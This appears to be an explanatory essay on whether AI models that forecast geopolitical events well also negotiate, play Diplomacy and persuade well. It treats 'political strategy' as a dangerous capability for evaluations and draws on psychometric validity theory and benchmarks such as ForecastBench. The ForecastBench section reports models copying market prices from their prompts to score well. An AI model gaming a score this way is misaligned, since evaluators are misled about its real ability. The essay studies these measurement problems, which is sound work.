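# Do AI models that forecast well also negotiate, play strategy games and persuade well? Testing for convergent validity

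## The claim being tested and the ideas needed to test it

In a forecasting test, an AI model gives the probability of a future event, such as a ceasefire between two countries before the end of June, and evaluators score the answer once the date has passed. In other tests, the model deals directly with people or groups who have their own aims. It may bargain over a contract, play the board game Diplomacy, act for a government in a simulated crisis (a wargame), or try to change somebody's mind in conversation. All these tests seem to require social modelling, which means representing what other people, groups or AI agents believe, want and will do, well enough to predict or influence them. If the scores all depend on one such ability, models that forecast well should also tend to negotiate, play and persuade well. Most of the ideas an evaluator needs to test this come from psychologists,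 who have long had to decide whether several tests of, say, anxiety measure the same thing.

### Political strategy as a dangerous capability

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should test general-purpose models for capabilities that could cause harm on a very large scale. They listed nine such capabilities. One is "political strategy", which they define as the "social modelling and planning necessary for an actor to gain and exercise political influence", not only in small-scale dealings but also in scenarios with several actors and a rich social context. Their example is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations.

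The example is a single sentence without data, in a column headed only "Could include". It also fits the definition of political strategy loosely, because that definition involves both social modelling and planning, and a forecaster does not have to plan.

Shevlane and colleagues give persuasion and deception their own rows in the same table, so they do not claim that forecasting, persuading and deceiving are one ability. Finding no correlation between the three would not show that the paper is wrong. The rows do overlap, because the deception row includes accurately predicting how a lie will affect a person, which is social modelling on any reasonable reading. A reader could draw from the table the hypothesis that all three share one ability, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

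There is a decent argument that models that forecast well should also negotiate, play strategy games and persuade well. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) treats geopolitical crises as an extreme case of reasoning about many actors, because states and other groups with conflicting incentives react to one another and set off second-order effects. A model that forecasts such a crisis by working out what each government wants is doing much of what a negotiator does. But a model could also score well by knowing how often ceasefires hold in general, and we can't tell from the score alone which method it used.

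Evaluators would like the hypothesis to be true because forecasting tests are cheap. They need a list of questions and a set of probabilities, which can be scored against what happens without a judge. The main drawback is delay, since outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive, as *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) points out. Persuasion tests usually need people to persuade, and Shevlane and colleagues note that automated evaluations save time and money compared with those that need human raters or partners. Negotiation tests can run between models, but their results are noisy. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reproduced one such benchmark and found that the hardest game differed from model to model. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B struggled most with game 2, and GPT-4 and Mistral-Small with game 1, so the choice of game could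 change the models' ranking.

If forecasting scores closely tracked scores on the other tests, a developer could run a forecasting test on every new model and save the human studies for models that score above some threshold. If they do not, a mediocre forecasting score could falsely reassure the developer about a model that is very good at persuading people.

### Constructs, and two kinds of validity

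Social modelling is what psychologists call a construct, an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from test scores. Psychologists infer anxiety, for example, from a questionnaire, sweating palms and friends' ratings. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how to defend such an inference when no single measure counts as the true one. Social modelling has no true measure either. Diplomacy wins also depend on moving armies well, so we can't treat them as the real thing and forecasting as a stand-in for it. Cronbach and Meehl thought it artificial to call one measure the "test" and the other the "criterion" unless someone had already shown the criterion to be an excellent measure of the attribute.

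Convergent validity is evidence that tests meant to measure the same construct give results that agree. If models that forecast elections well also negotiate well, that is convergent evidence for a shared ability. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test agrees more with tests of the same construct than with tests of other constructs. A forecasting test would lack discriminant validity if its scores agreed as closely with mathematics exam scores as with negotiation scores.

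*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) requires both convergent and discriminant validity, and its classic example of failure is a test of social ability. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared the subtests of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test with those of a test of "mental alertness", which covered learning, comprehension and vocabulary. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of his ten subtests. The three social ones (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, recognising mental states) correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, an average of 0.28. They correlated slightly more, at 0.33 on average, with mental alertness subtests of a different format, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate dimension. Similarly, if good forecasters turn out to be good negotiators too, their scores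 on both might still correlate just as strongly with tests of something else.

Campbell and Fiske also warned about method effects, which occur when two scores agree because the tests share a format, scorer or software setup, and not because they measure the same construct. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while ratings of courtesy and a word-association measure of courtesy correlated at 0.13, so the format of the test mattered far more than the trait. Similarly, if a forecasting test and a negotiation test both require answers in a strict layout, a language model that keeps getting the layout wrong will do badly on both. To separate the effects of trait and method, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods each, the multitrait-multimethod design named in their paper's title.

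Cronbach and Meehl argued that if the expected correlation does not appear, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation alone cannot show which. They also noted that the theory may itself predict a low correlation, if some other attribute helps on one test and hurts on the other. Caution might be such an attribute if it improved a model's forecasts but lowered its score in a game that rewards bold demands.

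*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies this framework to language models and argues that we should often suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, supports this view. It found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others on similar abilities, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

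### The Brier score and the statistics

Most forecasting tests report a Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). Lower is better. Suppose a model answers these three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two governments sign a ceasefire by 30 June? | 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
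| Will the finance minister resign by 30 June? | 0.3 | 0 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| Will parliament ratify the treaty by 30 June? | 0.6 | 0 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The Brier score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.163. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. Nearly three quarters of this model's penalty comes from the treaty question, so when there are few questions, one surprising outcome can change a model's rank a lot.

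The error is squared so that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an event. If it assigns probability *p* and reports *q*, its expected score under *p* is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, where the score is lowest and therefore best. For example, a model that assigns 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24 if it reports 0.6 and 0.40 if it reports 1.

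An evaluator compares two tests by computing the correlation between models' scores on them. Pearson's correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's, written ρ, applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the models. If four models have evenly spaced forecasting scores and, from worst forecaster to best, earn 10, 11, 12 and 40 points in a bargaining game, Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is the same on both tests. Pearson's is 0.81 because the score of 40 is far above the line through the other three.

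The sign of the correlation is easy to misread. A model that is good at both forecasting and Diplomacy has a low Brier score and a high win rate, so the raw correlation between the two tests is negative if the hypothesis is true. Researchers often flip the sign for readability, as Lee and colleagues do when they compare Brier scores with a capability index.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if someone repeated the test. If ten models play twenty games of Diplomacy each and rank quite differently over the next twenty, the first ranking was mostly luck, and we should expect it to correlate only weakly with forecasting scores. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between very different ways (validity). By that standard, a high correlation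 between two batches of forecasting questions mainly shows that the forecasting test is reliable.

Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on most others, and this common dimension is called general capability. A new model that beats its predecessor at mathematics, for example, will usually beat it at coding too. Shevlane and colleagues expected results on dangerous capabilities to often follow general capability, so forecasting and negotiation would probably be positively correlated even if social modelling did not exist as a separate ability. A partial correlation can, in principle, account for this by measuring the correlation that remains between two scores when a third variable, here general capability, is held constant.

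### Models as the subjects of a study

Psychologists developed these methods for people, who are numerous and mostly unrelated, but here the subjects are AI models. Lee and colleagues compared two forecasting tests using about thirty models, which is a large sample for this field. Ten come from OpenAI. Five are versions of xAI's Grok, including two pairs that differ only in whether the model reasons before it answers. Closely related models are likely to share strengths and weaknesses, so thirty models provide less information than thirty unrelated people would.

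Model lists also go out of date quickly. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same strategy game as Lee and colleagues' benchmark and was published about four months later, yet the two have no models in common. An evaluator who wants to combine forecasting scores from one paper with negotiation scores from another will often find that hardly any models appear in both.

Psychologists struggle to get the same participants through many different tests, but Freiesleben observes that running more tasks on the same language models is easy. A full comparison of models mostly requires someone to decide to do it.

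### The nearest thing to direct evidence

Four searches of the arXiv preprint server in late 2026 found no study that correlates models' forecasting scores with their scores in Diplomacy, negotiation, wargames or persuasion. Someone may still have done this work, because the searches did not cover the wider web or the news, and a developer may hold unpublished results.

Some studies come close to testing this claim. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked models on fifty computer-generated betting games and on ten card games with no betting, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.83. Skill at one sort of strategy game seems to carry over to another, but this comparison covers only games.

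Lee and colleagues gave models a report on a session of Freeciv, an open-source relative of the Civilization series, at turn 60. The models then gave probabilities for events in later turns, such as a civilization's treasury passing some threshold. Across 30 models, scores on these forecasts correlated at 0.43 with scores on real-world questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, and at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Skill at forecasting the game was therefore no more closely related to real-world forecasting than to general capability. The models did not play the game themselves. The civilizations were ordinary computer opponents following fixed rules, so Lee and colleagues caution that the skill may not transfer to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries.

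Li and colleagues also tested how well forecasters understand the actors. Besides asking for forecasts, they asked eleven models to rank the civilizations on hidden traits such as aggression, which the game engine records. Their composite score correlated with three real-world forecasting leaderboards at between 0.79 and 0.95, and with a general-capability index at 0.76. They conclude that the score tracks something specific to forecasting. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because each leaderboard comparison rests on four to six models, and the pooled correlation is 0.73, no higher than the correlation with general capability.

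The results on hidden traits are more interesting for the claim about political strategy. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as city counts and treasuries, but when asked which of two civilizations was, for example, more aggressive, it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast less well but was right 56% of the time. That gap is small, but even a statistical predictor with privileged data on the civilizations' behaviour reached only 59%. At least in this game, the model that forecasts best can have no detectable ability to judge the actors' traits.

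Li and colleagues also had four of the models advise another model as it played the game. Advice from Kimi K3, the best forecaster of the four, lowered the player's score by 0.66 points relative to plans the player had reviewed itself, while advice from Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.40 and 1.28 points. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern. In the longer games, only Kimi K3 and one other model advised, and the statistical interval around the benefit of advice included zero.

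## What each kind of test demands, and what is known about people

In Li and colleagues' game, the best forecaster among the advisers gave poor advice. This would be unsurprising if advising takes skills that forecasting does not. Forecasting, strategy games (Diplomacy and wargames), negotiation and persuasion require some of the same skills, but not all. The fewer skills two tests share, the less closely we should expect their scores to agree.

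### The component skills

The table rates how much each kind of test depends on seven skills. The ratings come from reasoning about the tasks, not from data. A base rate is how often a kind of event happens, such as the share of ceasefire talks that end in a signed agreement.

| Skill | Forecasting | Diplomacy and wargames | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing base rates | Much | Little | Little | Little |
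| Inferring beliefs and goals | Some | Much | Much | Some |
| Predicting a choice | Some | Much | Some | Some |
| Predicting how others respond to one's own move | None | Much | Much | Much |
| Choosing an action | None | Much | Much | Some |
| Wording a message | None | Much if players can talk, otherwise none | Some | Much |
| Keeping to a plan | None | Much | Some | Little |

Only some forecasting questions require the forecaster to infer people's beliefs and goals. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a tournament in which people forecast world events. One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, which depended heavily on what a few powerful people wanted. Another was whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu. For a question on whether the oil price would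 pass $115, a numerate forecaster could look up how far the price was from $115 and how often it had moved that much in the same length of time. A forecasting score averages over all these questions, so it can be high even if the forecaster understands very little about people.

In a negotiation test, base rates matter less because the designer usually fixes what each outcome is worth to each side. The hard part is finding out what the other side cares about. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) used an exercise in which a recruiter and a job candidate bargain over eight issues. The bonus is worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter, and the reverse is true of vacation time. If points rise evenly along each scale, settling halfway on both issues earns the pair 5,600 points, while giving each side its way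 on the issue it values more earns them 8,000. A negotiator who assumes the other side has the same priorities will miss this trade.

Diplomacy players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so each player has to predict choices that their own order cannot influence, much as a forecaster does. But a player also has to pick a good order and keep a campaign going over many turns. In full-press Diplomacy, which allows free negotiation, players must also win allies by message. In no-press Diplomacy, they send no messages.

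Some arguments would move almost anybody, so a model that writes them well could score highly on a persuasion test without knowing what the particular listener believes. The rating for inference about the listener would be higher for a long conversation, in which the persuader can find out what is holding the listener back.

The forecasting column is empty from the fourth row down, and the other tests hardly need the skill that forecasting needs most. A model that loses track of its plans could top a forecasting leaderboard and still lose at Diplomacy, so a low correlation between the two would not show that either lacks social modelling. If social modelling is what the tests have in common, forecasting should correlate most strongly with no-press Diplomacy, which relies heavily on predicting choices and doesn't involve wording, and most weakly with persuasion.

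### Predicting as an onlooker and as a participant

The most important difference is whether the predictor can affect the outcome. An onlooker, whose forecast has no effect, needs only one probability for the event, while a participant needs a probability for each move they could make and then has to choose a move.

Suppose a government and a rebel group are about to hold talks. If the government opens by offering a prisoner exchange, the rebels will sign a ceasefire with probability 0.7. If it opens by demanding that they withdraw, they will sign with probability 0.1. Outsiders think the two openings are equally likely, so they should forecast a ceasefire with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

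A forecaster who understands the rebels can do that sum and report 0.4. Another forecaster, who knows only that 40% of similar talks end in a signature, also reports 0.4. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.24, so the forecasting test does not distinguish them. If each then negotiates for the government, the one who understands the rebels offers the exchange and gets a ceasefire 70% of the time. The other has no reason to prefer either opening, so picks at random and gets a ceasefire 40% of the time.

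Evaluators can narrow this gap by asking the question again once the opening is public. The forecaster who understands the rebels then moves to 0.7 or 0.1 and has an expected score of 0.15, while the other stays at 0.4 and has an expected score of 0.24. Conditional questions can have a similar effect. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, forecasters estimated the probability of another successful North Korean nuclear detonation if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and if it did not.

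A participant needs to know what effect an action would have, and even a conditional forecast does not quite provide that. The committee might add names because it has seen signs of a coming test. Tests would then tend to follow new listings even if the listings themselves discouraged testing. A forecaster should use that pattern to predict tests, but a committee member should not use it to decide whether to add a name.

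Taking part in a dispute can also make a person's predictions about it worse. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an experiment in which Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) told half the participants that they would act for the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would act for the defendant. Everyone then read the same briefing and estimated a fair judgement. The two groups interpreted the briefing in self-serving ways, and their estimates diverged. So even somebody who forecasts other people's disputes well may misjudge their own. To find out whether this happens to AI models, evaluators have to record a model's predictions while it plays, as a few experiments do.

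### What distinguishes accurate human forecasters

Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. The forecasts came from a tournament run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, which also chose the questions. Forecasters needed at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological tests and political knowledge tests before they started.

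Forecasting was a stable skill. The internal consistency of the Brier scores, a measure of reliability, was 0.88. Mellers and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed an average of more than half a standard deviation apart on the rest. People who did well on one region, question format or time span also tended to do well on others. These results are good evidence of a single forecasting ability, but they mainly show reliability because every question called for the same kind of answer.

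These are the correlations with accuracy, with the sign flipped so that a positive number means better forecasts:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often the person updated a forecast | 0.49 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Working in a team (assigned at random) | 0.30 |
| Intelligence, combined score | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge, combined score | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning (assigned at random) | 0.17 |
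| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The correlation between forecasting accuracy and intelligence is probably lower here than in the general population, because the sample was unusually able. On a short test of resisting the obvious wrong answer, the forecasters averaged 2.10 out of 3, about the same as MIT students. Practice also seems to matter, since the correlation between accuracy and a pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

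None of these variables measures perspective-taking, empathy or bargaining skill, so we can't tell from the study whether social modelling helps people forecast. The best statistical model used seven of the variables and had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, and so accounted for about 41% of the variation. If a reliability of 0.88 means that about 12% of the variation is noise, nearly half comes from lasting differences between people that the model missed. The true share is probably larger, because Mellers and colleagues calculated the 0.64 on the same data they used to fit the model. Social modelling might explain some of these differences. In a companion paper, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters* (2015), Mellers and others credit the success of the tournament's top performers to cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation and enriched environments.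 They don't list insight into other people as a separate explanation.

The strongest predictor of accuracy in people was how often they updated their forecasts. As one would expect, this effect disappeared when Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast. Many tests of AI models ask for a single probability per question and so leave out updating, which makes these results harder to apply to AI.

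### Perspective-taking in negotiation

There is better evidence that thinking about the other side helps negotiators. Galinsky and colleagues ran three studies with MBA students taking negotiation courses. They separated perspective-taking (considering what another person thinks and wants) from empathy (connecting with what the person feels).

In the first two studies, pairs bargained over the sale of a service station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller needed a job after a sailing trip and the buyer needed managers, so if they discovered these needs, they could agree on a lower price plus future employment. In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs reached such a deal. Pairs who described themselves as perspective-takers in a questionnaire were more likely to succeed (p = 0.050), and empathy had no significant effect.

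That first result is fragile because the regression had eight predictors and only eleven failed negotiations, and the students filled in the questionnaire a week after bargaining, when they already knew how they had done. The second study is more convincing because the researchers randomly assigned instructions to the buyers in 76 pairs. Pairs reached a successful deal 76% of the time when the buyer was told to work out what the seller was thinking (perspective-taking), 54% when the buyer was told to imagine the seller's feelings (empathy), and 39% when the buyer focused on their own role (control). The success rate for perspective-taking differed significantly from the rate for the control group (p = 0.01) but not from the rate for empathy (p = 0.089).

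The third study used the recruiter and the job candidate, with 73 pairs and a maximum joint score of 13,200 points:

| Recruiter's instructions | Joint points | Recruiter's points | Pairs reaching the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 10,961 | 5,515 | 12% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 11,711 | 5,092 | 22% |
| Imagine the candidate's thoughts | 12,150 | 6,220 | 40% |

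The difference in joint points between the first and last rows is a fairly large effect, and the instructions account for about 16% of the variation. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings also raised the joint total somewhat, but the extra points went to the candidates.

Galinsky and colleagues never scored whether the perspective-takers were right about the other side, which is a serious gap for our purposes. They measured how much people described themselves as habitual perspective-takers, and then the effect of instructing people to take the other side's perspective. The results show that trying to understand an opponent helps in these exercises, but leave open whether people who predict opponents more accurately earn more, which is the human version of the claim about AI models.

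The benefit also depends on the task. Debra Gilin, one of the co-authors, later worked on experiments that included a coalition-building game. Scientific American reported that empathy helped more than perspective-taking in that game, and that telling volunteers to focus on empathy doubled their chances of a match. If different social tasks call for different ways of understanding people, social modelling may not be a single ability even in humans.

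### Predicting a conflict by acting it out

Green's study comes closest to comparing onlookers with participants. He took six real conflicts whose outcomes were known, disguised some of them, and collected forecasts in three ways. Some people, mostly students, read a description and picked the likeliest decision from a list (unaided judgement). Twenty-one game theorists did the same using their expertise. In the role-plays, groups made up mostly of students acted out the dispute, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast. Much of the data on unaided judgement and role-play came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

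| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Deal over a distribution channel | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
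| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Onlookers were no better than chance on average. The game theorists' advantage came mainly from the drug company case, where the role-players were all members of one board and nobody represented the consumers. Without that case, the game theorists averaged 28%, the same as chance, and role-play averaged 61%. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) makes the same point, though Armstrong was not a neutral commentator because he had supplied much of the data. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a follow-up with eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, found that game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-play 62%.

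Groups of students role-playing a dispute could reproduce the real decision, which other students reading the same material could not predict. The role-players pursued the interests on their briefing sheets, reacted to one another, and ended up roughly where the real parties had, without having to foresee anything. So people may be able to act as a party to a conflict would without being able to predict, from outside, what the parties will do. But this is evidence about methods rather than individuals. Each role-play pooled the efforts of several people who had longer with the problem than most of the onlookers, and we can't tell from the study whether the better forecasters would also have made better negotiators.

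Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested whether onlookers could get the same benefit by imagining themselves in each party's position. They collected forecasts about nine conflicts, 101 from 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they treated as experts, and 107 from 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing and 60% for groups that acted out the conflicts. One version of the abstract reports no improvement, while the published version reports a small one. Either wording is defensible, because with about a hundred forecasts per group, the difference from chance is around one standard error or less.

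Taking the other side's perspective nearly doubled the rate of deals in the service-station exercise but barely helped people forecasting conflicts on paper. The tasks and outcome measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but a plausible explanation is that participants can check their guesses about the other side, while onlookers cannot. A buyer who wonders what the seller wants can ask, and the answer corrects a wrong guess. Galinsky and colleagues note that the service-station deal depended on the buyer drawing out the seller's plans. *Be Mindwise*, an article in Behavioral Scientist, describes putting yourself in another person's shoes as a mixture of egocentrism and stereotyping, which would explain why it helps so little without feedback.

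Base rates seem to have helped the onlookers more. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who worked systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, while experts without a formal method were right about a third of the time. Expertise did not appear to improve accuracy. If the same is true of AI models, the best conflict forecasters may be those that best recall and match precedents, a skill of limited use in negotiation.

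None of these studies gave the same people both a forecasting test and a negotiation or strategy game, and none measured persuasion. A study that tested the same people on all these skills may exist, and it would be much better evidence than results combined from separate samples.

### From people to models

The table of component skills should apply to AI models without much change, because it describes the tasks. A recruiter, whether a student or a language model, will miss the trade if they never find out that the candidate cares most about the bonus. The correlations found in people are much harder to carry over, because a correlation depends on the population as well as the two tests, and people differ from one another for different reasons than models do. Some people forecast better because they keep checking the news and revising their numbers, while differences between models come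 mostly from their size, data and training.

These skills plausibly go together more closely in models than in people. A trade union negotiator can spend ten years bargaining without practising election forecasting, but a language model learns from transcripts of pay talks and from election analysis in the same training run. Larger models trained on more text are usually better at both. Predicting the next line of a negotiation also gives a model practice at working out what the speaker wants.

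Suppose instead that forecasting and negotiation have only intelligence in common, or general capability in the case of models. In the tournament, intelligence correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.22. If it correlated with negotiation scores at 0.30, an illustrative figure, forecasting and negotiation would correlate at 0.22 × 0.30, or about 0.07. For models, Lee and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.48 between forecasting and general capability. If negotiation correlated equally with general capability, forecasting and negotiation would correlate at 0.48 × 0.48, or about 0.23, without any social modelling. We should therefore expect higher correlations in models than in people even if the claim about political strategy is false.

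Later stages of training can change one skill without affecting the others. A developer might train a model on thousands of past forecasting questions, which gives it practice with probabilities but not with bargaining. Training a model to be agreeable might make it a softer negotiator without changing its forecasts. A model's skills can be uneven, as GLM-5.3's were in Li and colleagues' game.

Unlike a single person, one model can also play every party to a dispute. If acting out a conflict works as well for models as Green found it did for groups of students, a model that negotiates well could forecast a ceasefire by simulating the talks a hundred times and reporting how often they end in a signed agreement. Its negotiating skill would then improve its forecasting score. The correlation between the two scores might therefore depend on whether the harness, the software that controls a model's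 prompts and tools during a test, allows the model to run the simulation.

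## Choosing a forecasting score

An evaluator can take forecasting scores from a public leaderboard or run a new test. Using a leaderboard saves the work of running a test and waiting for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known one, ForecastBench. ForecastBench's published forecasts are very useful for comparing forecasting with negotiation or Diplomacy, but its overall score is much less useful because most of what goes into it has little to do with social modelling.

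### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that collects questions from nine sources every night. Every two weeks the institute draws a set from this pool, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit probabilities. By August 2026 each set had 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data. Each set is half dataset questions and half market questions.

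The program creates dataset questions by fitting time series into a template. For example, one question is whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. The series come from ACLED (a record of conflicts and protests), the statistical databases DBnomics and FRED, Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities per question, for dates between a week and ten years away.

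Market questions come from platforms where people bet on events or forecast them, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The answer to each question is a single probability. The question file also contains the platform's own forecast (the market price) from ten days before the deadline.

Systems that enter in different months answer different questions, so a raw Brier score would favour systems that got easier ones. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 0.7, a model forecast 0.8, and the event happened. The market's squared error is 0.09 and the model's is 0.04, so the model's adjusted score is −0.05. A score below zero means the model beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty must be estimated from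 how well forecasters do on them.

ForecastBench has three leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Questions | What entrants may use | When a system appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Dataset only | Same as tournament | After 225 dataset questions resolve, usually about 10 days |
| Tournament | Both kinds, weighted equally | Tools, added context, fine-tuning, several models at once | After 50 days |
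| Baseline | Both kinds | The model alone, without news or the market price | Due to close |

Rankings are more stable after the 50-day wait, but they remain somewhat noisy. Dominus cites the institute's finding that after 50 days only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

### How AI systems compare with the best people

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people who have long done well in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081.

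Nine months later the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Systems from Cassi AI (one-sided p = 0.41), xAI (two entries, both about 0.15) and Google DeepMind (0.14) were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy but do not establish it. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

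The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. By August 2026, only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, and the institute warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but searches up to 5 December 2026 found no results from it.

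Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. But the objection is reasonable, because updating was the strongest predictor of accuracy among the human forecasters Mellers and colleagues studied.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, makes a fairer comparison. Its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the median forecast of ten professionals with that of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind (95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead). In the second quarter of 2025, they had been 20.03 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for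 the next season, which is well within the noise (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The two organisations' results are compatible. Teams of bots and elaborate forecasting systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters, and neither result shows whether the machines or the humans are more accurate.

To correlate forecasting with negotiation, the evaluator needs to know how models differ from one another. A model's distance from superforecasters adds no information about those differences.

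### What the overall score mixes together

In many of ForecastBench's questions, no identifiable person or group decides the outcome. A share price, for example, depends on thousands of traders. Even the question about protests in Niger is probably best answered by looking at how much the monthly count usually changes.

The market questions are closer to what we want, but they are mixed too. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls some of them dataset questions "in market clothing", such as those about the price of a commodity on a given date. Two examples the institute gave in July 2026 were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether that month would be the warmest July on record. Dominus also found that about half the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so their outcomes already seemed nearly certain.

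Social modelling may count for little in the overall score. Suppose a fifth of market questions (a guess for illustration) depend on decisions by identifiable actors, and no dataset questions do. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so these social questions make up a tenth. A model that beat its rivals by 0.10 on the social questions, a very large margin for a Brier score, would gain only 0.01 overall.

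Cassi gained almost as much by checking its forecasts against the market. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that when Cassi's forecast differed a lot from the market price, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it. The version with this step beat the version without it by nearly 0.01.

Cassi's entry is also a system that combines several models. According to Bastani and colleagues, it wrote sub-questions, searched for news, filtered the results, collected forecasts from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and had another model weigh the reasoning. Even xAI's much simpler entry averaged eight forecasts from a Grok model with search tools. An evaluator who compares Cassi's forecasting score with GPT-5's negotiation score is comparing a whole system with one of the models it uses.

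In a review of its own tournaments, Metaculus found that the five best bots with elaborate harnesses scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models in a plain harness. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good harness raised scores by about as much as nine months of model progress. If developers give only some models good harnesses, the leaderboard partly measures the developers' work on those harnesses.

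### Copying the market and the "copier line"

A system that sees the market price can score well without forecasting anything. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus worked out what score pure copying would earn, and called it the copier line. The calculation uses the Brier Index, ForecastBench's main scale since March 2026, on which always answering 0.5 earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100:

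Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

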